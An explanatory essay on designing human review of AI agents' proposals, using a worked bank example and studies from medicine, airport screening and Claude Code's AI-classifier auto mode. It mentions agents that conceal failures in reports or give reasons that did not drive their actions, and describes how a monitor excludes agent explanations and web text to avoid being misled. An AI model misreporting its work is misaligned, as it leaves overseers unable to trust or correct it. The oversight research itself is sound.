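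The two studies make it plausible that people look less carefully when they are used to having help, but they are weak evidence of lasting damage. Neither study includes people who learned the job with AI from the start. Any loss also has to be weighed against the benefits of AI assistance. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Looking less carefully is most dangerous when the AI is wrong or unavailable, and a bank employs reviewers mainly for those occasions.

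### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. Because the agent does the work, the user also knows less about the details and gradually loses the skill to judge them. If the developer then trains the agent on approvals from tired users, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later reviews even weaker.

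The evidence for these steps is uneven. For fatigue, they rely largely on programmers' own accounts and older research into automation. For the loss of skill, they cite studies including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a task quite different from a reviewer's job. They present the training loop as a possibility. It resembles what happened when Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for a weaker judge's approval, but that judge was another model, and its abilities did not decline during the experiment.

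One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions while the plan is still unfolding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The colonoscopy results are consistent with both views.

Their remedies can be useful even if the full argument is wrong. Most come from earlier research on people and automation, and some have been tested in experiments. Two are new, and the paper does not test them. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

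### Presenting the proposal

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Tests of this have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from an AI system. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they saw it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these three versions less.

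*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no overall advantage in having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis. The trial gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The 43 doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing it. The 27 who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent. The three-point gap could easily be chance, since the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

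The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because the AI alone scored about 90 per cent, so a doctor who simply copied it would have improved. The order matters most when the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not plant errors. The bank's agent is right 99 times in 100, so showing its proposals first might also give the best average accuracy. But the bank employs reviewers to catch the 1 per cent that are wrong, and an independent view is more valuable for that.

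Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had been given them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. The bank should therefore keep a reviewer's notes from the agent until both have recorded their answers. For a repayment plan, the reviewer could read the file and write down the monthly instalment she would set. If she has written 120 euros and the agent proposes 310, she can start by checking the reason for the difference. Doing this for every 15-euro refund would waste her time.

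The bank should also show her evidence she can check, and display it more prominently than the agent's account of itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports or give reasons that did not drive their actions, and that users can assume a report is accurate just because it has citations.

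In Everett's trial, the AI stated that one patient had a fever, but a doctor noticed that the patient's temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The doctor could catch this because the measurement was in the case notes. The bank's screen could likewise show the original records first and put the agent's explanation behind a button. Xu is quoted in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner", so the explanation may still be useful to an experienced reviewer.

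Another choice is whether to ask for approval of each step or of a whole plan. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's standing payments to a new account and asks for permission twelve times. Each step looks harmless, and by the ninth the reviewer is approving them without reading. She may miss that step eleven closes the old account before step twelve moves the rent payment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the steps interact, though they do not report an experiment measuring its effect on the share of errors reviewers catch.

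A reviewer who approves a whole plan at once can miss a mistake in a long list of steps, and the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. If the bank approves plans, its payment system should refuse any action that differs from the approved version. Changes that the agent cannot reverse, such as closing the old account, should come last and still require separate approval.

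### Organising the reviewer's day

Reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis provides some evidence that such feedback helps people work with AI. The bank can send each reviewer the results of audits and complaints on her cases, including objections that proved unfounded. Planted errors can supply some of the missing feedback on wrongly granted refunds, which customers rarely report.

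Breaks and rotation are meant to limit fatigue, which no screen design can remove. Rotating reviewers too often wastes expertise, because a reviewer may move to repayment plans just after learning where the fraud agent tends to fail. Rotating them within a day avoids some of this, since they keep returning to the same kinds of proposal.

Practice without AI has some experimental support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed. Some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes midway through. When the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than people who had left it on throughout. This was a short laboratory task, so it supports brief spells of manual work as a way to restore attention but does not establish how much practice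 preserves a skill over years.

At the bank, each reviewer might spend an hour a week settling disputed payments from the original records, without seeing the agent's proposals. That would use 10 of the team's 250 weekly reviewing hours, or 4 per cent. The cases would still be settled, and the bank could compare the agent's decisions with those of people who had not seen them.

The work also has to be tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. They wanted a clear role,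 some insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other reviewers. These are reports of how the work felt, so the bank would still need to find out which approach catches more errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets for the number of cases handled and excluding reviewers who gain from an approval. A reviewer whose bonus depends on closing 200 cases a day has good reason to ignore the other improvements on this list.

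### Planted errors at the airport

Airport security staff have worked with planted errors for decades. Software called *threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If she lets the bag pass, it displays a message that she missed an artificial threat. It records the result either way.

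The system measures the catch rate during ordinary work, when screeners do not know which bag is a test. It also gives them immediate feedback and makes targets less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people catch more of the rare targets that followed.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, warn against judging a screener on a few images. They recommend pooling results until the sample is large enough and using a large library that represents the objects screeners need to find. Difficulty varies with the angle of the object, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is, so two equally skilled screeners may get different scores if they see different images.

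A wrong refund takes more work to fake than an image of a knife, because its date, amount and supporting documents all have to be consistent apart from the planted mistake. The bank also has to make sure the refund is never paid, so the payment system should hold a secret list of planted proposals and refuse to execute them, even after a reviewer approves. Once the reviewer has decided, the screen can show her that the proposal was a test. Staff should know that the bank plants errors, but not when.

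### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, their chance of catching all of *n* planted errors is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29. Reviewers with a lower catch rate would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 29 supports a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

To support at least 95 per cent in the same way, the reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors, and for 99 per cent they would have to catch 299 out of 299. To allow one miss and still support 90 per cent, the bank needs 46 planted errors. It must choose the number in advance, because these figures don't apply if a manager keeps adding errors until the score looks good enough.

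Usually the reviewers will miss several. If they catch a share *p* of *n* errors, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95 per cent range for the true catch rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* is 1.96.

For 80 caught out of 100, this is (0.819 ± 0.081)/1.038, or about 71 to 87 per cent. The range narrows slowly as the bank plants more errors:

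| Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76–84% |

If the bank plants 20 errors a day, it will have planted 100 after a working week. At ninety seconds each, reviewing them takes two and a half of the team's 250 hours. A hundred errors are enough to estimate roughly what share the team catches, but each of the ten reviewers will have seen only about ten. A reviewer who caught eight could be one of the best or could usually miss half, so the bank should not rank its staff on a week's results.

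Comparing two designs takes more planted errors. Suppose the bank wants to know whether having reviewers record their own view first raises the catch rate from 70 to 80 per cent. It needs about 290 planted errors under each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 20 planted errors a day, testing both designs takes about six weeks. The bank should assign cases to the two designs at random, because otherwise a quiet month or a new version of the agent could produce the same change.

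The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors in a week, and investigation confirmed 76 real errors among the other proposals they stopped. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 95 real errors (76/0.80), and about 19 got through. If the catch rate were anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent, between 11 and 31 would have got through.

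Finding those errors by auditing approved proposals would take far longer. In the bank's original example, five of the 1,886 approved proposals were wrong. Auditing 300 of them at random would find fewer than one of the five on average, and auditing a single proposal can take an hour. The bank still needs to audit a few, because an audit can uncover a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

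### Why approval rates and review times are only symptoms

Most organisations already record how often reviewers approve and how long they take. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, harder cases that take no longer to review, and disagreements that become rarer as the day goes on. A manager can use these records to decide when to look more closely.

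Approval rates are poor measures of whether reviewers catch errors. On the bank's original figures, reviewers approve 94.3 per cent of proposals. If their catch rate fell from 75 to 25 per cent and nothing else changed, they would stop ten fewer proposals a day, and the approval rate would rise to 94.8 per cent, a change nobody would notice. Halving the false alarms would be an improvement, but it would also raise the approval rate, by about two and a half points. A rising approval rate can also mean that the agent has got better.

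Review time is informative mainly at the extremes. The Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have read the patient's file. But a reviewer who spends ninety seconds may be reading the wrong document, and one who has become quicker may have learned where to look. If the bank sets a minimum time, some reviewers will leave the window open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this problem and employers using such data to judge staff.

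### Making the test realistic and counting false alarms

A high catch rate on easy errors can hide a low one on difficult errors. Suppose half the bank's planted errors are wrong amounts, of which reviewers catch 95 per cent, and half are refunds for payments the customer really made, of which they catch 40 per cent. The overall catch rate is 67.5 per cent. If four fifths of the agent's real errors are such refunds and the rest are wrong amounts, the catch rate in ordinary work is only 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40, or 51 per cent.

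The bank should therefore draw its planted errors from mistakes that audits and complaints have uncovered, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and report the catch rate for each type. It learns less from a hundred variations on five old mistakes than from a hundred different ones. It should also ask someone outside the review team to try to pick out the planted cases by their appearance. An odd timestamp or a customer number from a retired series is enough to reveal a planted case, and reviewers will tell each other about it.

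The number of planted errors can also distort the result. If the bank made a tenth of proposals wrong for one test week, reviewers would probably become more alert, and the score would overstate how well they perform in other weeks. Planting 20 errors a day raises the share of wrong proposals from 1 to about 2 per cent. If this makes reviewers more careful, the bank benefits, but the bank should keep planting errors at that rate for as long as it relies on the score.

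Planted errors don't measure how often reviewers stop correct proposals. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and intervening on bad outputs while trusting good ones. To test the third standard, the bank needs the false alarm rate. A second reviewer with more time can investigate a random sample of the proposals stopped in a day. The bank can then estimate how many of that day's stopped proposals were correct and divide by the total number of correct proposals that day.

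Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′*, which is the catch rate's position on the standard bell curve minus the false alarm rate's position. Before the bank's manager urged reviewers to be stricter, the catch rate was 75 per cent and the false alarm rate was 5 per cent, so *d′* was 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. Afterwards, the rates were 90 and 20 per cent, so *d′* was 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. Sensitivity had not improved, and 297 more customers a day were waiting for actions that should have gone ahead.

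## Dividing reviewers' time when proposals outnumber them

The bank's ten reviewers have 3,000 minutes a day between them to check 2,000 proposals. Better screens and regular feedback can make those minutes more productive, but they don't add any. The bank can have its reviewers check every proposal quickly or only some of them properly. Which is better depends on how much reviewers miss when they hurry.

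### Everything quickly or a quarter properly

The example has so far assumed that reviewers catch 75 per cent of errors when they spend ninety seconds on each proposal. Suppose planted errors show that they catch only 20 per cent at that speed, but 80 per cent if they take six minutes. At six minutes each, they can examine 500 of the 2,000 proposals.

| How reviewers spend the day | Proposals examined | Wrong ones among them | Catch rate | Wrong ones stopped |
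|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety seconds on every proposal | 2,000 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Six minutes on a random quarter | 500 | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Six minutes on the riskiest quarter | 500 | 15 | 80% | 12 |

Both catch rates are assumptions. The 15 in the last row is also an assumption, based on the bank being able to rank its proposals well enough to put three quarters of the errors in the top quarter of the list. The other figures are calculated from the bank's workload, which is invented for this example.

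The first two rows tie because the hurried reviewers examine four times as many proposals but catch a quarter as large a share of the errors in them. More generally, suppose reviewers pick proposals at random, spend *t* minutes on each and catch a share *c*(*t*) of the errors in them. They examine 3,000/*t* proposals a day, of which 1 per cent are wrong, so they stop 30 × *c*(*t*)/*t* errors a day. The bank should therefore look for the reviewing time that makes *c*(*t*)/*t* largest. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of errors at three minutes per proposal, they would stop six a day, more than at either ninety seconds or six minutes.

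If the original catch rate of 75 per cent had been right, reading everything would have stopped 15 errors, more than the 12 in the sorted row. So the bank should measure the catch rate at two or three reading speeds before it rules out reading everything.

Although the two approaches tie, they differ in false alarms. If reviewers wrongly stop 5 per cent of the right proposals they read, those who read everything stop 99 right proposals a day, while those who read a random quarter stop about 25.

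### When work arrives faster than it leaves

These figures assume that the bank lets the other 1,500 proposals go ahead unexamined. If it instead holds every proposal until someone has spent six minutes reviewing it, the backlog grows by 1,500 each day. After a five-day week, 7,500 proposals are waiting. That is fifteen days' work, so the last customer in the queue waits three weeks for her refund. After another week the wait is six weeks, and it keeps growing as long as proposals arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

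Hiring just enough reviewers to match the average rate of arrivals would still leave proposals waiting, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and highly variable review times, the average wait before a review starts is *r*/(1 − *r*) times the average review time, where *r* is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. If reviews average six minutes, the average wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, 54 minutes at 90 per cent and almost five hours at 98 per cent. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a tenth of the day and cuts the team to match may therefore make the waits much longer.

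A backlog also pressures people to shorten each review, so the bank could end up spending ninety seconds on each proposal without anyone having decided that it should.

### Queues at software companies

Software companies already have this problem. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to figures repeated in rikngeek's newsletter article *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, teams that use AI heavily merge 98 per cent more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes awaiting review, but review time has gone up by 91 per cent.

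The meaning of these figures depends on what "review time" covers. If it is the time spent reading each change, the total work of reviewing has nearly quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8). If it runs from submission to decision, much of it may be waiting, and about 3.8 times as many changes are open at any moment. The figures are only a rough sign of a growing queue, because they are second-hand and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

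Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) give better figures in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own staff. They found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agent sessions spent 80 per cent of their elapsed time waiting for a person. "Meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions. That is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much of the working day people spend managing agents.

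The study also estimated how long an employee would need just to read one week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word an agent produces, but reading is only the first step in checking the output.

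The agents make it hard to choose what to read. One engineer compared them to children who treat an unopened juice box as being as urgent as a bleeding finger. Some employees now have one agent sort the requests that others send. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't address whether idle agents are a problem. At the bank, they would be a problem only if customers were waiting too.

Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Adopters produced far more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Code may also survive only because nobody has time to read it and notice its faults.

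### Five ways to shorten the queue

The bank could cap the agent at 500 proposals a day. Reviewers could then give each one six minutes, and only one wrong proposal would get through. But if 2,000 customers still need something every day, most of them would have to wait, including some whose accounts thieves have broken into. A cap works better for proposals that nobody asked for, such as offers to restructure a loan that the customer is repaying without trouble.

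Refusing proposals is harsher. If the bank turned away 1,500 a day without looking at them, it would stop about 15 wrong ones and 1,485 right ones. The bank would do better to refuse by rule, for instance by sending back any refund that arrives without the shop's confirmation. That rule would also block honest customers whose shop has gone out of business, so the bank needs another route for them.

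Requiring evidence with each proposal can help as much as sorting does. If the right documents cut the average review from six minutes to two and the catch rate stayed at 80 per cent, reviewers could examine 1,500 proposals a day. Even if they picked proposals at random, they would see 15 errors and stop 12. This fails if the agent chooses the documents, because it may attach ten pages of loosely relevant records and leave out the one that casts doubt on the proposal. The bank should specify which documents it wants and have its own systems fetch them.

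Random sampling lets 16 of the 20 errors through, so it is more useful for finding out what is going wrong than for stopping errors. If Monday's sample contains three wrong refunds from the same shop, the bank can pause all of that shop's refunds on Tuesday. The sample is of very little use if nobody has the authority to do that. No bank should rely on sampling to catch errors that it can't tolerate even once.

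Sorting by risk did best in the first table, but a good ranking needs more than the chance that a proposal is wrong. It should also take account of the harm a mistake would do and how long the check takes. Multiplying the chance by the harm and dividing by the minutes gives the expected saving per minute of reviewing, if the check always finds the error:

| Proposal | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Minutes to check | Saving per minute |
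|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a 15-euro fee | 1% | €15 | 1 | €0.15 |
| Refund a disputed 180-euro payment | 1% | €180 | 60 | €0.03 |
| Transfer 6,000 euros | 1% | €6,000 | 2 | €30 |

At 40 euros an hour, a minute of reviewing costs 67 cents, so only the transfer is worth checking routinely. An hour on the disputed payment is worth the cost once the chance of an error passes 22 per cent (40/180), for example after two reviewers have objected. "Harm" has to include harm to customers, or repayment plans will end up last on the list.

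### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on sorting by risk. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to look at the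 marks only after reading the images. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The final results came from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are the cancers that screening missed. The table combines both papers:

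| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and the cancer detection rate rose with almost no change in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, the trial's measure of missed cancers, was 0.88 times as high in the AI group as in the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range stays below the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the AI arrangement met their standard, but the trial does not establish that it misses fewer cancers.

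The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have been found at the next one, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer.

The bank would go further than the Swedish clinics, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram, because it would leave 1,500 proposals a day unread. The software in the trial both sorted the images and helped radiologists find cancers, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The trial also measured workload by counting readings, so the saving in minutes may be different.

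### Why some reviews should stay random

A risk score can be much better at finding the errors that people already catch than the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. It gave the top score to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0 per cent for the old version.

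Some interval cancers grow so fast that there may have been nothing to see at screening. Even so, anyone who judged the two versions only by the cancers radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement and no sign of the weakness.

Swedish researchers can count the cancers that screening missed because most eventually cause symptoms, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. The bank has no similar record of customers it wrongly paid. If its reviewers look only at high-risk proposals, it won't learn what is wrong with the rest. If it then uses the errors they found to update the risk score, the score will get better at detecting the kinds of error that it already rated as high-risk.

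The bank can avoid this by setting aside 50 of the 500 daily reviews for proposals drawn at random from the rest of the list. Reviewers would then stop about 11 errors a day instead of 12. The loss would probably be smaller, because the 50 proposals they skip to make room would be the least risky of the 500 high-risk ones.

In return, the random reviews can warn the bank when the agent starts making more mistakes. Suppose an update to the agent makes 2 per cent of the supposedly low-risk proposals wrong, or about 31 a day. Reviewers who saw only the high-risk list would see none of these errors. With 50 random reviews a day and an 80 per cent catch rate, the chance of finding at least one within a working week is 98 per cent. The random cases should look like any others on screen, since a "low risk" label could lead reviewers to check less carefully.

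### A model in which checking falls behind

The bank's shortage of reviewers could be temporary, or it could get worse as agents improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will get worse unless society invests heavily in checking. Their model lines up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task *i* two costs:

- The cost to automate is *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI.
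- The cost to verify is *w* × *t*(*i*)/*S*, where *w* is the wage, *t*(*i*) is how long the true outcome takes to emerge, and *S* is the experience of the people who check.

The delay *t* can be milliseconds for an error in a computer program or years for an investment in a new company. A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to pay.

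To see what happens as computing power grows, set the wage to 1 and suppose that the firm can afford to check half of all tasks, whether they are easy or hard to automate. The share of tasks that are cheap to automate is then equal to *K*. If *K* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the four zones in the model change as follows:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 30% → 45% | Runaway risk zone: 30% → 45% |
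| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 20% → 5% | Pure tacit zone: 20% → 5% |

In this example, AI takes on more work that people can check and more work that they can't. Catalini and colleagues usually track the danger with the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. The gap rises from 10 to 40 percentage points. The size of the runaway risk zone is a better guide to the danger because the gap is a net figure, as they acknowledge, in which tasks that people can check but machines can't yet do offset some of the risky ones.

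The affordable half can also shrink. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice, and lose a fixed share of it over time. If automation halves the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves, and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires, which fits the first step in this argument. Experts may not solve the problem, because one who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much costs more per check.

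Catalini and colleagues conclude that using AI without verification becomes "privately rational", meaning that the firm gains even if everyone else is harmed. Suppose 5 per cent of the bank's repayment plans for self-employed customers are wrong, and each wrong plan costs the bank 100 euros and the customer 900. A forty-minute check that always found the error would cost about 27 euros per plan and prevent an average loss of 50 euros, so it would be worth doing. But the bank would bear only 5 euros of that loss. By skipping the check, it saves 22 euros per plan, while its customers lose an average of 45. The bank would check if it had to compensate them, which is why Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability for firms.

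This part of the argument is sound wherever someone else bears the harm. But the model's assumption that only verified work adds to output, while the rest wastes resources and adds risk, goes too far. At the bank, 1,980 of 2,000 proposals are right whether or not anyone checks them. Leaving the 15-euro refunds unread is sensible for both the bank and its customers.

### Does checking have to take human time?

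The prediction that checking will fall behind depends on the formulas for the cost of automating and the cost of verifying. Computing power lowers the first but does not appear in the second, which falls only if people become more experienced, accept lower wages or see results sooner. That is a fair description of someone reading a repayment plan, but not of a proof checker or a set of software tests, which run without a person and get cheaper as computing does.

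Catalini and colleagues answer this by counting a check as execution once it becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test. Human verification then consists of the checks that nobody has managed to measure. This makes the premise partly true by definition and leaves open how large the unmeasured part is and how fast it shrinks.

Examples from mathematics and software suggest that human reviewers can still have a lot of work left after automated checks. A computer could establish that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was valid, but five experts still had to work out whether it proved the right theorem. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests. Mammography suggests that reviewers' work can also shrink substantially. Reading the images seemed to need two experts, but the Swedish trial cut their readings by 44 per cent without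 reducing the share of cancers found.

The formula also counts the delay separately for every task, although an organisation can often test a method of checking once and then use it many times. The Swedish researchers needed at least two years of follow-up to count the missed cancers, but other clinics don't have to wait two years after each mammogram before they rely on the result. The bank might spend 200 hours, or 8,000 euros, making sure that an automatic check for duplicate refunds works. That is less than two cents for each of the 500,000 proposals it handles in a year. It would have to repeat some of this work when the agent or the payment system changed, but the staff time needed would no longer grow with the number of proposals.

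A bank could also try to save time by having a second AI system do the reviewing. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. They assume a large penalty for this in their model, but its actual size depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

The bank can test the premise on its own work by measuring once a year, for each type of proposal, how many minutes of human time per proposal it needs to reach an 80 per cent catch rate. If that number keeps falling for refunds but stays at forty minutes for repayment plans, the bank can move reviewers from refunds to plans. It should be slow to let the agent propose more plans than those reviewers can read.

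## Letting a second AI system check proposals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to show its user an approval prompt before most actions that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most subscription plans would start in *auto mode*, in which a second AI model approves or blocks those actions instead. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how well the check works, which are useful to a bank considering the same step, though they come from the company that sells the product.

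### What the check examines and when it asks

Auto mode sends only some actions to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that fixed rules apply first. The user or an administrator can write a rule that allows a command, refuses it or requires the user to approve it. The agent can then read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, except in a few protected locations. The classifier checks the remaining actions, mainly commands and internet connections.

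The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these are left out because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and a web page could contain text meant to mislead the check. The restriction makes the check more independent of the agent but gives it less information. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

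By default, the main outcomes are:

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send code or passwords to an untrusted outside destination | The check always refuses. The user must leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| Destroy existing files, release software to customers, or merge a code change that no person has approved | The check refuses unless the user asked for that exact action |
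| Install components that the project already lists | The action goes ahead |
| Anything under an "always ask" rule | The user decides |

A general request doesn't count as asking for a specific action. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up the repo" does not permit it to overwrite the project's shared history.

After a refusal, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. In unattended runs, nobody can approve a blocked action, so the agent skips it and carries on with its other work. For most actions, the user therefore now supervises the agent instead of approving each step.

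### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the AI check stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, but the AI check's rate stayed flat. Tiredness is the obvious explanation for the testers' fall, though part of it may reflect which testers got that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

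Anthropic also reports that the AI check stopped 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped 6 that the AI check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | AI check stopped it | AI check let it through | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person let it through | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the AI check made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands that the AI check missed, which is about 16. They stopped 6. Put another way, people caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the AI check also caught, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed. With independent mistakes, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trials. (That assumes the commands were all different. A few deceptive ones, shown to many testers, could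 produce the same pattern.)

People and the AI check tend to miss the same cases, probably because some dangerous commands look routine to anyone who reads only their text. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but users would again have faced a prompt before every action. A bank that adds a hurried human sign-off to an AI check may gain as little.

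### How people use the prompts in real work

Outside the trial, Claude Code's users accept 97 per cent of approval prompts. Most of the commands in those prompts are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. It is stronger evidence when compared with how users respond to whole plans, 39 per cent of which they reject.

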